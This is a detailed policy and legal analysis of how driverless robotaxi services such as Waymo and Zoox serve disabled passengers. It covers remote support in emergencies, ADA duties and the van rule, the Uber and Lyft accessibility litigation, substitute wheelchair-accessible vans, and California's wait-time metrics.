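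Staff have limited control over the car. Rider Support can delay its departure for someone who needs longer to reach it, or end a trip so that it pulls over. A separate team, Remote Assistance, gives the driving software information and suggestions, such as a way around an obstruction. A third team, Event Response, can move the car remotely, but only in rare cases, at very low speed and over a very short distance, such as from a freeway lane to the shoulder. It can also authorize police to switch the car to manual driving.

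Waymo's agents call 911 if they learn of or see an apparent medical emergency that needs an ambulance, if someone needs medical help after a collision, or if they see possible criminal behavior. When a car cannot continue, staff may order the passenger another Waymo and send roadside workers or a tow truck. Waymo gives no typical arrival time for roadside workers, who are the first of its employees who could physically help a passenger.

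Waymo keeps a record of every contact with Rider Support and sorts these records by the type of problem. It could therefore publish how long passengers wait for help and how their calls end.

### When something goes wrong

The table compares what a capable driver could do, what remote staff could do, and what happens if nobody responds.

| Event | Driver | Remote support | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
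| Seizure | Stops, turns the passenger on one side, calls an ambulance if necessary and stays | Calls 911 and gives the car's location, if an agent notices | The car drives on to the destination |
| Passenger will not get out | Talks, waits, walks the passenger to the door | Talks over the loudspeaker or sends someone | The car stays at the curb with the passenger inside |
| Crash or fire, and the passenger cannot walk | Frees the passenger and pulls them out | Calls 911 and gives instructions | The passenger depends on passersby |
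| Stalled car | Explains, finds another ride, moves the wheelchair | Helps the software, orders another car, sends roadside staff | The passenger waits or phones a friend |
| Deaf or non-speaking passenger needs help | Gestures, writes or types | Chats by text through the passenger's phone | The passenger texts somebody else |

A rider having a convulsive seizure cannot press a button for help. If no agent is looking at the cabin, staff may find out only when he doesn't get out at the end of the trip. An agent who sees the seizure can tell medics where the car is and speak to him as he recovers, but cannot keep his airway clear. Waymo could let riders with epilepsy ask for an agent to check the cabin every few minutes. Most seizures end within a few minutes without treatment, so these riders should also be able to say in advance when they want an ambulance. The same instruction would help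 a taxi driver who knows nothing about epilepsy.

Waymo's list of adverse events has no entry for a passenger who simply stays in the seat. The nearest entry covers harassment, threats and possible crimes. In those cases, staff end the trip, call 911 and may close the rider's account. An agent could think an autistic man who is shouting and hitting the window is dangerous, and police would then be the first people to reach him. Some human drivers would call the police too. Riders should be able to name a relative or support worker in advance for the agent to phone first.

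Waymo also tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or gear shift, and tampering can end the trip or lead to a police report. A woman with dementia who drove for 50 years may reach for the wheel out of habit. The Zoox cabin has no steering wheel, so it suits her better in this respect.

In a crash or fire, the passenger most at risk today is one who has moved from a wheelchair to the car seat. She may be able to open the door, but she can't get away from the car unless she can reach her wheelchair or crawl. A driver could pull her out, but a remote agent can only call for help.

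A driverless van with a wheelchair space would need an escape plan before it carried anyone. At the U.S. Access Board's *Public Forum on Inclusive Design of AVs* (2021), a member of the public asked how passengers would unlock their wheelchairs and put out the ramp if the power failed. Federal guidelines require ramps to work by hand, but that helps only if someone there can operate them. On the Swedish buses, one child in a wheelchair could undo the front straps but could not reach those behind the chair. A driverless van needs a release that works without electricity and is within the passenger's reach, and another that a firefighter can find from outside.

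Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California, and it could add wheelchair releases to that training before such a van entered service. Its agents already ask about injuries after a collision. They should also ask whether the passenger can get out alone and tell 911 the answer. The car's outside speakers can play messages to people nearby, so adding a recorded request to help a trapped passenger would cost almost nothing.

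When a car stalls, most passengers need only a replacement, but someone whose wheelchair is in the trunk also needs a person to move it to the second car. A blind passenger has to find the second car in a place that wasn't chosen for boarding. For someone with dementia, changing cars may be the hardest part of the trip. The carers interviewed by Haghzare and colleagues wanted a failing car to stop gradually, give clear instructions and alert whoever was monitoring the ride.

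Deaf riders can do as well with remote support as with many drivers. Waymo lists the same typical answer time for chats and calls, and a driver who does not sign has little advantage over an agent who types. But if an agent asks over the loudspeaker whether anyone is hurt, a deaf passenger may not answer, and the agent may conclude that she is unconscious.

The cabin screen already shows instructions when something interrupts a trip. It could also show the agent's question with large "yes" and "no" buttons, which would help people who have lost their speech after a stroke and also find typing difficult. The buttons should also work for a deaf companion, since the cabin's help button opens a voice call and only the account holder has the app's chat. The app's emergency button dials 911, and not every American emergency center accepts texts, so an agent on chat should be ready to call 911 for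 a deaf rider.

### Cameras, consent and booking for someone else

Carers often want to watch the ride, and the Michigan design for autistic passengers would let them, but Waymo's cabin cameras are for the company's staff. A passenger with paranoid thoughts may find cameras and the voice of someone she cannot see worse than a driver. Colley and colleagues recommend that passengers at least be able to turn off sound signals. An operator could let her turn off routine announcements and could show safety messages as text, but it cannot promise that nobody will watch her or speak to her.

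The *CCD Letter on Accessibility in Autonomous Vehicle and Surface Transportation Legislation* (December 2025), from a coalition of disability organizations called the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, asks Congress to protect passengers' privacy. The coalition wants companies to get a person's permission before sharing their health, disability or location data, or using it for commercial or tracking purposes. This raises the question of whether a company would need the passenger's permission before letting a carer, such as a parent, follow the trip on a map, since that is also tracking.

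Forsblad and colleagues cite research in which people with intellectual disabilities were most concerned about having control and choices. Saved destinations can give a rider more control as shortcuts, for example by letting a man who cannot spell an address go to work alone. But they reduce his control if the car will take him nowhere else, because his carer then decides whether he can visit a girlfriend. A fixed list makes sense for someone who no longer knows where she is going, but it should not be the default for every rider with a cognitive disability.

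In California, Waymo requires account holders to be at least 18, and anyone younger must ride with an adult account holder. The rules on accounts and minors in its plan do not cover a woman who wants to order a car for her 30-year-old brother with Down syndrome to ride in alone. As an adult, he can normally open his own account unless a court has appointed a guardian with power over such decisions. If he cannot manage the app, he needs someone to book for him.

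Ride-hailing companies have the same problem. In a 2016 filing that SEIU also reproduces, Uber quoted terms that barred customers from letting anyone else use their accounts. Such a rule is meant to prevent misuse, but it would also stop a support worker from booking on a client's phone. Uber relied partly on drivers to spot children traveling alone. Without a driver, an agent may have to judge age from a camera image, and a small adult who cannot explain that he is an adult could lose his ride.

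An operator could avoid much of this by letting an adult rider name a helper who can book rides, track them and take calls from support. The rider would choose which of these powers to give and could withdraw them. A court-appointed guardian would make these choices only where the guardianship covers them.

This arrangement has to allow for people whose abilities change. One Toronto interviewee described a family that thought a relative with dementia was driving safely until they saw the car's side mirror hanging off. A robotaxi rider's decline would not show up as damage to a car, but she might call support more and more often to ask where she was. Waymo would have a record of every call and could tell her family about them if she had given permission while she was well.

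## What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires when there is no driver

When Congress passed the ADA in 1990, every taxi had a driver, and some of the duties it gives taxi companies are jobs only a driver could do. A company that removes the driver still has to treat disabled passengers fairly. It is mostly unsettled who must then do the driver's part, because the important court cases have concerned Uber and Lyft, which use human drivers.

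Title III of the ADA, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids private companies "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people" from discriminating against disabled passengers. This clearly covers Waymo. It probably also covers Tesla's robotaxis, even though Tesla mainly sells cars, because a regulation cited in the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025) against Uber extends the duties to any subsidiary or distinct division whose main business is transport.

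The detailed rules are in Part 37, the Department of Transportation's *Transportation Services for Individuals with Disabilities*, whose appendix includes advice for paratransit agencies. Part 37 classifies any service without a fixed route and schedule as "demand responsive", which puts a robotaxi in the same broad class as a taxi.

### Who carries out each duty

The last column of this table is an inference from how driverless services work today.

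| Duty | In a taxi | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Carry any disabled person capable of using the service | Driver | Software, and support staff who can end a trip |
| Accept service animals | Driver | Nobody has to act, but staff who see the animal on camera must not object |
| Charge nothing extra because of a disability | Driver and company | Billing software, and whoever reviews cleaning and no-show fees |
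| Make reasonable changes to policies | Driver or company | Company, through app settings or support staff |
| Help stow a wheelchair or walker | Driver | Nobody, unless the company sends a person |
| Operate the ramp and secure the wheelchair | Driver, if the vehicle has the equipment | Automatic equipment or a person sent to the car |
| Give information in a form the passenger can use | Driver | App, cabin screen, recorded speech and support staff |
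| Train staff to assist disabled people properly | Drivers | Remote support and roadside staff |
| Answer discrimination complaints promptly, with reasons | Company | Company |

Software can give passengers information at least as well as most drivers can. The department's list of acceptable aids includes audio recordings, captions and large print, which a robotaxi can provide at almost no cost per ride. The service rules, as copied by CustomsMobile, also require that blind passengers have a way to identify the right vehicle at stops that several bus routes share. Robotaxis have no fixed routes, so this rule probably doesn't cover five identical cars outside an airport. A blind rider could still request a change of policy to get the same help.

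The duty to help stow a wheelchair is much harder to apply to a driverless car. A taxi company may not refuse this help. An operator could argue that it has refused nobody, since it helps no passenger with anything. A rider who cannot lift her chair could answer that the rule requires companies to assist, and that this company chose to have nobody there to do it. The rider has the better argument, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by removing the employee who performs it.

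The operator might also argue that it is not a taxi company, and so has no duty to stow wheelchairs, because its cars have no driver. It could cite the Transportation Department's explanation, quoted in the Justice Department's complaint, that taxi services involve "calling for a car and a driver". Waymo would have trouble making this argument because it describes its own product as a driver. Even if the argument succeeded, the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The cheapest solution is to offer the human-driven substitute to people with folding wheelchairs as well as to those who need a ramp.

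Under Part 37, a company may offer a special service for disabled people but must not impose it on anyone who can use its regular one. Waymo therefore could not send a blind woman, or a man who loads his own wheelchair, to a van with a longer wait.

The protection covers only people who are "capable of using" the regular service, and nobody has tested what that means for a robotaxi. Kelsey Brickl cannot get into a Jaguar, so an operator would say she is not capable of using the service. A passenger with dementia can get in and ride but may not get out at the right place. The Department of Transportation forbids companies to require that a disabled passenger bring an attendant, but the operator could invite this passenger to name a carer who follows the trip, provided the passenger can decline.

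Companies also may not refuse people whose appearance or involuntary behavior offends or annoys others, but they may refuse service for violent, seriously disruptive or illegal conduct. An autistic man shouting alone in a robotaxi disturbs no driver or other passenger, so an agent would have little justification for ending his trip over the noise. The training rules require staff to know enough to distinguish involuntary behavior that is merely annoying from conduct that justifies refusing service.

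A robotaxi company can break the law through its fees even if no employee meets the passenger. The Justice Department regards a cleaning charge for a service dog's shed hair as an illegal surcharge. Software that bills every rider whose seat has hair on it will also bill guide-dog users, so the company needs a person or a rule to catch those cases.

Private companies and transit agencies must both make reasonable modifications unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. In California's federal courts, a rider must request a change and be refused before suing over it. A taxi driver can make an exception, for example by waiting three more minutes for a slow walker. A driverless car can wait longer only if an engineer has built in the option or an agent can override the countdown. An operator therefore needs staff with the authority to approve requests, and a record of their decisions.

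### Which vehicles must be accessible

No company has to buy accessible automobiles. But when a transport company buys or leases a new van with fewer than eight seats, counting the driver's, wheelchair users must be able to get into it and ride, unless the company can show that its system as a whole serves them as well as it serves everyone else. The same rule applies to any other new vehicle that is not an automobile, if the company uses it only for on-demand trips. According to FindLaw's copy of the taxi rule, a company that runs only automobiles does not have to add vans to have some accessible vehicles.

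Taxi companies avoided the van rule by buying used vans, since the statute covers only new ones. Casey's *A Loophole Large Enough to Drive an Autonomous Vehicle Through* reports that by 2015, 99.8 percent of public buses could carry wheelchair users, but only a very small percentage of taxis could.

The used-van exemption also meant that nobody had to settle what counts as a van, which neither the ADA nor the regulations define. The question came up in 2011, when New York City's taxi commission chose the new Nissan NV200 as its standard cab and disability advocates sued. They cited dictionaries and trade-magazine awards that called the Nissan a van, while the city cited federal rules that class it as a passenger automobile.

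The two sides disagreed about the length of the Nissan's hood. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's definition of a van, no part of the body can extend more than 30 inches ahead of the windshield's leading edge. The advocates' expert measured 29.3 inches to the front of the panel that opens, but the Nissan was over the limit when measured to the tip of the bumper. The city settled before trial and agreed to make half of its yellow cabs accessible by 2020, so the court never ruled on the definition.

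In 2016, Uber was about to offer its first self-driving rides, using new Volvo SUVs in Pittsburgh. Casey predicted then that driverless fleets would revive the question because their owners buy new vehicles in bulk. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla now run such fleets, and their vehicles raise the question in different ways.

| Vehicle | Probable class | Must it be accessible? | What no court appears to have decided |
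|---|---|---|---|
| Five-seat car (Jaguar, Hyundai Ioniq 5, Tesla Model Y) | Automobile | No | Whether an SUV can be a van |
| Waymo's Ojai, four seats | Van | Yes, unless the service is equivalent | Whether a minivan is a van |
| Zoox cabin, four seats | Van, or some other vehicle that is not an automobile | Yes, unless the service is equivalent | Whether the cabin is an automobile, and whether a company "purchases" a vehicle it builds |

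The Jaguar and the Ioniq 5 are almost certainly automobiles. The Model Y is less clear because it is an SUV, and Casey thought there was a "very real possibility" that a court would count Uber's Volvo SUVs as vans. That argument was always weak, and it would be harder to make today because so many ordinary family cars are SUVs.

The Ojai is probably a van. Reporters regularly call it a van or minivan, which is the kind of evidence the New York advocates used. Waymo could respond by citing whatever class the federal fuel-economy rules assign to the Ojai. It could also quote the judge in the Jackson case against Uber, who was not convinced that "van" and "minivan" mean the same thing, though he was interpreting Uber's list of permitted vehicles there, not the ADA.

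Zoox's cabin has no hood, so it fits the environmental agency's definition better than the Nissan did. Arguing that the cabin is a new type of vehicle would not help Zoox, because the law exempts automobiles but not new types of vehicle. Zoox would have to persuade a court that a cabin with facing seats and no driver's seat is an automobile.

Zoox and Tesla have a better argument in the word "purchase". The van rule applies when a company purchases or leases a vehicle, and Part 37 defines a new vehicle as one "offered for sale or lease after manufacture without any prior use". Zoox builds its cabins and keeps them, so on a literal reading it never purchases a vehicle. Taxi companies have not had to argue this because they do not build their cabs. A court might reply that Congress cannot have meant to favor a taxi company for building its own vans, or it might find a sale or lease between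 two of the company's subsidiaries.

The ADA's requirements would be clearer for Tesla's planned Robovan, because a vehicle for 20 people is not an automobile by any definition. If Tesla ran it on a fixed route, the van would have to be accessible, with no exception for equivalent service.

### What equivalent service means

The test covers the whole service and not any one vehicle. FindLaw's *Equivalent service standard* reproduces the list of points on which an on-demand service must treat disabled passengers as well as everyone else:

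- response time
- fares
- the area served
- hours and days of service
- availability of information
- the ability to make reservations
- limits on capacity or availability
- restrictions based on the purpose of the trip

The company must also provide the service in the most integrated setting appropriate to the passenger's needs.

If the Ojai is a van, Waymo may keep buying it without a ramp as long as wheelchair users get equivalent service some other way, for instance in human-driven vans that arrive as quickly and cost the same. The criteria for equivalent service do not include riding without a stranger, so giving wheelchair users a human driver while everyone else rides alone does not by itself make the service legally unequal. Congress chose to let on-demand companies rely on their system as a whole, which only makes sense if some of their vehicles are not accessible. That weakens the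 objection that a separate fleet is hardly an integrated setting.

A company can also comply by making each van it acquires accessible. If Waymo fitted every new Ojai with a ramp and a wheelchair space, the van rule would not require it to prove anything about wait times. According to Corada's copy of the Transportation Department's interpretation, the duty applies to each van a taxi company acquires unless the company already provides equivalent service.

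The company must prove equivalence, and the van rule has no exception for expense. Wheelchair users had neither advantage when they sued Uber and Lyft.

### How wheelchair users lost three trials

The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) identifies three cases in which wheelchair users went to trial over the lack of wheelchair-accessible vehicles on Uber or Lyft, and the plaintiffs lost all three. Judges had let such claims proceed early on, and some companies settled on confidential terms, but at trial the plaintiffs could not show that there was a reasonable way to provide the service.

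The San Francisco Bay Area case against Lyft began in 2019. According to Disability Rights Advocates' *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2019), a Bay Area customer who turned on the app's wheelchair mode received a text message that no accessible vehicles were available, with a link to a list of other services that included a 90-page transit guide from 2009. The plaintiffs wanted Lyft to change its policies, such as its driver incentives, so that wheelchair users would get equivalent service, but they did not ask it to buy vehicles. By the time of the ruling, Lyft had some accessible service in San Francisco, with longer waits and limited hours, but none elsewhere in the Bay Area, as Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Wins Lawsuit Alleging Lack of Wheelchair Accessibility* (2021) reported.

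Judge William Alsup ruled for Lyft in September 2021. The plaintiffs had asked for accessible rides within certain waiting times, which he held was a target without a plan for meeting it. The two sides disputed the cost, but he considered even the lowest estimate, $622 per ride, unreasonable for a company of any size. Providing more accessible vehicles would also be administratively burdensome, according to *Lyft Beats Wheelchair Users' ADA Claims After Bench Trial* (Simpson, 2021).

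Scott Crawford of Jackson, Mississippi, and Stephan Namisnak and Francis Falls of New Orleans made a simpler request, asking Uber to offer in their cities the wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) service it already ran in 11 others. All three use electric wheelchairs. In its *Order and Opinion* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected Uber's position on several points but ultimately ruled against the plaintiffs.

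Judge Richard Seeborg held that the request was specific enough because Uber could choose among methods it already used elsewhere, just as a building owner who must install a ramp can choose the materials. He also held that the change would not fundamentally alter Uber's business of providing rides on demand, even if the company had to hire an outside fleet of vans. He rejected Uber's argument that a reasonable change must cost almost nothing.

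The plaintiffs lost because the service would have cost a lot and achieved little. They had evidence of fewer than 10 wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) in each city, so bonuses for drivers were unlikely to work, and Uber's WAV rental scheme in Boston and Washington had attracted few drivers. The remaining option was a contract with a commercial fleet. One operator quoted about $800,000 a year for New Orleans, or $400 per ride, and about $550,000 for Jackson, or $1,000 per ride. Three vans would have run for 16 hours a day on weekdays and 10 hours a day at weekends, while Uber's ordinary cars are available around the clock.

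The vans would have spent most of their time waiting. The New Orleans figures imply about 2,000 rides a year from 15,600 hours of service, or one ride for nearly every eight hours that a van and driver were on duty. Uber completed about 5 million trips in the city in the year before the trial, so a 16-cent fee on each trip would have covered the cost. The judge thought such a fee might succeed, but the plaintiffs had no reliable evidence of how much business Uber would lose if it charged a fee and its competitors did not.

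Uber got its quote from a single company a few weeks before trial, and the judge thought the price was very possibly inflated. The plaintiffs still lost, because they had to prove that the change was reasonable and had no cost estimate of their own that he trusted. He warned against reading the decision to mean that no such lawsuit could succeed. He wrote that getting around one's hometown matters more than access to a single amenity.

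The judge also found that Uber's ban on vehicles with altered seating kept WAVs off its platform in both cities. This did not help the plaintiffs either, because he reasoned that there were too few WAVs for them to have a likely chance of being matched with one even if Uber lifted the ban. Their claim under the van rule had failed before trial.

The remaining trial was probably *Lowell v. Lyft* in New York. At the end of the trial, Judge Philip Halpern said it was a shame that a company like Lyft could not find a reasonable way to serve wheelchair users, according to Wheelchair Travel's *Lyft Access Trial Concludes, Verdict Weighs on Judge*.

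A similar Bay Area suit against Uber, *Independent Living Resource Center San Francisco v. Uber Technologies*, never reached trial. The judge sent it to private arbitration and closed the file in January 2023 after more than three years without activity, according to Beggs and Glavota (2020). Ride-hailing customers generally accept an arbitration clause when they sign up, which is probably why the Lyft plaintiffs limited their case to people who had never downloaded the app. It may also be why Crawford and the New Orleans plaintiffs had not downloaded Uber's.

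### What blind riders and the Justice Department have won

Blind riders have done better, though through settlements rather than verdicts. The National Federation of the Blind sued Uber in 2014 over drivers' refusals to carry guide dogs. In the 2016 settlement, Uber agreed to remind drivers that they must accept service animals, remove those who knowingly refused one, make complaints easier to file and refund wrongful cancellation charges. When the monitoring period ended in 2020, the Federation asked the court to extend it because drivers were still turning its members away. The judge refused, finding that Uber had substantially complied and had reduced discriminatory incidents, "albeit only slightly".

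Also in 2020, Lyft settled with the Justice Department over drivers who refused passengers with folding wheelchairs and walkers. Lyft paid $42,000 to four people and a $40,000 penalty. Its policy now requires drivers to help stow the device "unless physically unable to do so". That exception makes sense for a driver with a bad back, but it would apply to every ride if a driverless operator relied on it.

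The wait-fee case comes closest to something a driverless service might do. Uber charged passengers who took more than two minutes to board, including people who needed the time to take apart and load a wheelchair, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Justice Department sued in November 2021, and Uber settled the next year, offering several million dollars to more than 65,000 users. Disabled riders can now certify once that they need longer and pay no wait fees after that. If Waymo charged a blind woman a missed-ride fee because she needed more than five minutes to find the car, she would have much the same complaint as Uber's customers. Waymo could avoid this by offering the same one-time certification.

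The Justice Department's larger case against Uber, filed on September 11, 2025, is still pending. The National Federation of the Blind put the amount sought at $125 million. Between May 2023 and April 2025, passenger Julie Tamez traveled without a guide dog, and no Uber driver arrived and then refused her. She then began traveling with a dog and had at least 15 refusals by September, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Opposition to Uber's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026). Because the same woman was using the same app, the comparison largely rules out the ordinary reasons drivers cancel.

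Uber asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it is a technology company and that its drivers were responsible for any discrimination. The court refused on March 5, 2026, holding that the government had alleged enough control over the drivers for the case against Uber to proceed. The government still has to prove those allegations.

On November 9, 2026, the department brought a similar suit against Lyft, seeking $53 million. James Rath, one of the passengers, says in ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026) that Lyft did not follow up on his complaint until he posted about it on social media, and then gave him a $10 credit. Lyft disputes the allegations and says drivers who break its rules face consequences up to permanent removal.

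The two lines of cases ended differently mainly because the plaintiffs asked for different things. Blind riders and people with folding wheelchairs wanted companies to enforce their existing policies with cars already on the road, while Crawford wanted vehicles that were not available. The Justice Department also has stronger remedies. Private plaintiffs under Title III can obtain only a court order requiring change, while the department can seek damages and a civil penalty as well.

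### Which defenses would work for a company that owns its cars

The Congressional Research Service's April 2026 overview mentions no ADA case against a driverless operator, but it covers only Uber and Lyft, so such a case may exist. The Justice Department's two pending suits also concern human drivers. The rest of this section is therefore inference from the ride-hailing cases.

Two arguments that Uber often makes would fail for a company that owns, maintains and dispatches its own driverless cars. The first is that the company merely sells technology. Courts have repeatedly rejected this argument from Uber, and one judge remarked that "if Uber is a technology company, so must be Yellow Cab". The second is that independent drivers are to blame, which would fail because the company's own software and staff decide who gets a ride. The company would still be responsible if it hired contractors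 to answer support calls, since Part 37 covers service that a company provides through a contract. When Uber takes the booking and Motional runs the car, a passenger could reasonably sue both, because courts have held that a company need not own vehicles to have duties under the ADA.

Uber argued unsuccessfully that providing wheelchair-accessible vehicles (WAVs) would fundamentally alter its business. A driverless operator could make a stronger version of that argument against an order to put an attendant in every car, because its product is a ride with no employee on board. An order to send a human-driven van on request would not change that product, particularly for Waymo, which already sends such vans in some cities. Offering the service in one city does not oblige a company to offer it in another, as Judge Seeborg noted, but it makes it hard to argue that the service would fundamentally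 alter its business.

Cost would still matter, but the calculation would change because a fleet owner chooses every vehicle, whereas Uber could say that it had no control over whether drivers bought WAVs. If the owner's accessible vans also carried passengers who walk, they would not stand idle for most of the day, as the New Orleans vans would have. Uber's witness objected that a van busy with other customers is not free for a wheelchair user. That is a serious problem if a city has only three vans, but a small one if it has three hundred.

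Plaintiffs would still have to propose something concrete. Judges rejected the idea that Lyft should try one measure after another until something worked, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this makes cases harder for plaintiffs when the technology is new and no solution is proven. A wheelchair user who demanded automatic docking in robotaxis would have only evidence from prototypes and a few dozen volunteers. She would do better to ask for a human-driven service that the operator already runs elsewhere at a known cost.

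Arbitration clauses would also apply without a driver, because robotaxi customers accept terms in an app as Uber customers do. The clauses do not bind the Justice Department, which is not a party to those terms.

An operator's strongest defense is the exemption for automobiles, which covers only those that run ordinary cars. Waymo was safest legally when its whole fleet consisted of Jaguars. Each new Ojai gives a wheelchair user or the Justice Department a chance to ask a court whether it is a van. Waymo would then have to show either that the Ojai is an automobile or that people like Brickl already get a ride as quickly, as cheaply and at the same hours as everyone else, while the plaintiff would not have to propose a solution or prove its cost.

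## Human-driven vans as a substitute, and how to test whether the service is equal

If a court decided that the Ojai is a van, Waymo's defense would depend on the human-driven vehicles it offers to people who cannot get into its cars. The quality of that substitute service varies greatly by city.

### What the operators offer

In San Francisco and Los Angeles, a rider can request a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) by turning on the WAV setting in the Waymo app's accessibility menu. According to Waymo's help page *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, a person drives the WAV, and the rider can phone the driver before the pickup. The driver helps the rider in and out and fastens both the wheelchair and the occupant restraint, but will not stay with the rider for long outside the vehicle, for example to sign them in at a hospital.

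In Phoenix, a rider who needs a wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) has to phone Waymo's support staff, who order it for her. In Las Vegas, Waymo gives her the phone numbers of three taxi companies. Waymo's help page covers no other city, although the company also carries passengers in Miami, Austin and several others.

Waymo offers the service to people with mobility disabilities "who cannot ride in our fully-autonomous cars". A woman who can move to a car seat but cannot load her folding wheelchair should qualify, since she cannot make the trip without help. A support agent could read the phrase more narrowly and tell her to order an ordinary car. Waymo could prevent this by adding a sentence to the page saying that riders like her qualify.

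| Operator and place | What a rider who stays in her wheelchair gets | How she books |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco and Los Angeles | Human-driven WAV | In the app |
| Waymo, Phoenix | Human-driven WAV | By phone, through Waymo's staff |
| Waymo, Las Vegas | Numbers for three taxi companies | By phone, on her own |
| Tesla | Referral to other companies | On her own |
| Zoox, Las Vegas | No room for a wheelchair in the cabin; state law requires a referral | On her own |
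| Uber | Human-driven WAV in some cities | In the app |

Uber has an advantage here because its customers can order a robotaxi or a human-driven WAV in the same app. *Wheelchair Accessible Rideshare* (Che, 2026) reports that Uber charges the same for a WAV as for a standard UberX ride in Britain. Lyft offers wheelchair rides in nine US markets, but not in Las Vegas.

Che points out that a passenger who is given only a phone number still has to reach another company, agree on a fare and get a booking. This is hardest for people with more than one disability. A man who uses a power wheelchair and whose speech strangers cannot understand over the phone can book a Waymo WAV on his own in Los Angeles, but probably not in Las Vegas.

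### What the public figures show

California collects the data that would show how well these services work. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies in the commission's pilot programs, which cannot charge fares, must report how many wheelchair-accessible vehicle (WAV) rides people requested, how many failed because no WAV was available, how many the operator refused, and how many it completed.

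Companies that charge fares, such as Waymo, file more detail. The commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the data have a row for each trip, including unfulfilled requests, and cover wheelchair accessibility. Companies must also sort complaints by type, including wheelchair access. The commission posts the files for public download. It redacted some fields in the reports up to early 2024 because Waymo had claimed they were confidential.

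Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a summary of the files, shows that Californians requested 3.9 million Waymo trips in the last quarter of 2025 and that the company fulfilled 95.5 percent of them. It gives no separate rate for WAVs, but the overall rate is the right benchmark for them.

A 2022 Verge article reposted on thevergetoday.pages.dev gives an older count, citing a commission report that Waymo had provided 11 human-driven WAV trips in San Francisco. Driverless passenger service in California was tiny then, so the count is almost useless for judging service today. Neither figure shows how long riders waited for a van.

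Human-driven services in other cities suggest what is achievable. New York's Accessible Dispatch program sends accessible taxis on request. According to Che, it provided over 66,000 rides in 2024, and passengers waited 11 minutes on average, two minutes less than in 2022. Toronto found that between January 2023 and March 2024, waits for accessible taxis and ride-hailing cars were 60 to 160 percent longer than waits for comparable ordinary trips.

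### Why a small fleet means long waits

If idle vehicles sit at random points across a city, with an average of d per square mile, the chance that none is within r miles of a passenger is e^(−πdr²), because a circle of that radius covers πr² square miles. Integrating that chance over all distances from zero upward gives the average distance to the nearest vehicle, 1/(2√d) miles.

The fleet sizes and the speed in this table are invented. The city covers 100 square miles, and vehicles average 12 miles per hour.

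| Idle vehicles | Number per square mile | Average distance to the nearest | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 robotaxis | 3 | 0.29 miles | 1.4 minutes |
| 60 WAVs | 0.6 | 0.65 miles | 3.2 minutes |
| 30 WAVs | 0.3 | 0.91 miles | 4.6 minutes |
| 24 WAVs | 0.24 | 1.02 miles | 5.1 minutes |
| 6 WAVs | 0.06 | 2.04 miles | 10.2 minutes |

With six idle WAVs and 300 robotaxis, the nearest WAV is on average about seven times as far away as the nearest robotaxi. If the WAV fleet is a tenth the size of the main fleet, the nearest WAV is 3.2 times as far away, and if it is a fifth the size, 2.2 times. With six WAVs, nearly one passenger in five would have no van within three miles, while with 300 robotaxis, almost no passenger would be that far from one.

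The calculation assumes that vehicles travel in straight lines at the same speed and that the company always sends the nearest one. Real streets lengthen the trip, but by roughly the same proportion for both fleets, so the ratio changes little. An operator can do better than random placement by parking its vans near hospitals and hotels, or by taking bookings in advance. But trips in progress make a small fleet worse than the formula suggests. Two of them occupy a third of a six-van fleet, and if all six vans are busy, the next passenger has to wait until one is free.

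Halving the average distance to the nearest idle van takes four times as many idle vans, because distance varies inversely with the square root of density. Operators could achieve this by sharing vans. If four companies each kept six idle WAVs for their own customers, a customer's nearest van would be about two miles away on average. With one shared dispatch system, the distance would fall to one mile without any company buying a van. In Toronto, 55 percent of disabled users surveyed supported centralized dispatch.

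### Requested trips or completed trips

An operator can make its wait times look short by leaving out the people who never got a ride. California regulators and disability groups have argued about how the rules for Uber and Lyft should handle this, as Streetsblog California's *The Controversy Over How to Regulate Wheelchair Service by Uber and Lyft* describes.

A 2018 state law makes ride-hailing companies charge a fee, which the commission set at ten cents per trip, to pay for better WAV service. A company that performs well enough can temporarily stop paying the fee to the state. The law refers to response times for 80 percent of WAV trips "requested", but in 2021 the commission decided to count 80 percent of completed trips. The commission also requires companies to complete a minimum share of requests. The strictest minimum, in San Francisco, was due to reach 75 percent. A company that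 just met both standards there would provide an on-time ride for 60 percent of requests (80 percent of 75 percent).

The choice can also put companies in the wrong order. Both companies in this table are invented.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| WAV trips requested | 100 | 100 |
| Completed | 75 | 90 |
| Completed on time | 60 | 70 |
| On time, as a share of completed trips | 80 percent (passes) | 78 percent (fails) |
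| On time, as a share of requested trips | 60 percent (fails) | 70 percent (fails) |

Company B carries 15 more people and reaches 10 more on time, but only Company A passes the commission's test. Company B could pass by dropping some of the requests it expects to answer late.

Three disability organizations asked the commission to reconsider, and it refused in June 2022. It said they should have challenged the definitions when it first adopted them. It also argued that a ride that never comes has no response time, because under the law, response time runs from the request to the vehicle's arrival. It added that failed requests already count against a company under the completion standard. The groups replied that a request with no response cannot be among the 80 percent that got a timely response. Several San Francisco agencies and the Los Angeles County transit authority supported the groups,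 and Uber supported the commission.

The groups' method is better for judging a service, whatever the statute means. An official can treat a failed request as a wait that never ends, then report the median and 90th percentile waits instead of an average. Company A's 90th percentile wait would be "never", because a quarter of its customers never got a ride.

The commission closed the proceeding in January 2026, and the state has extended the program until 2032, according to the commission's *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026). None of these standards applies to Waymo, because the commission regulates driverless services as charter carriers and not as ride-hailing companies, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission has a separate rulemaking for driverless services, but its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers permits, airports and purpose-built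 vehicles and does not list wheelchair access as an issue.

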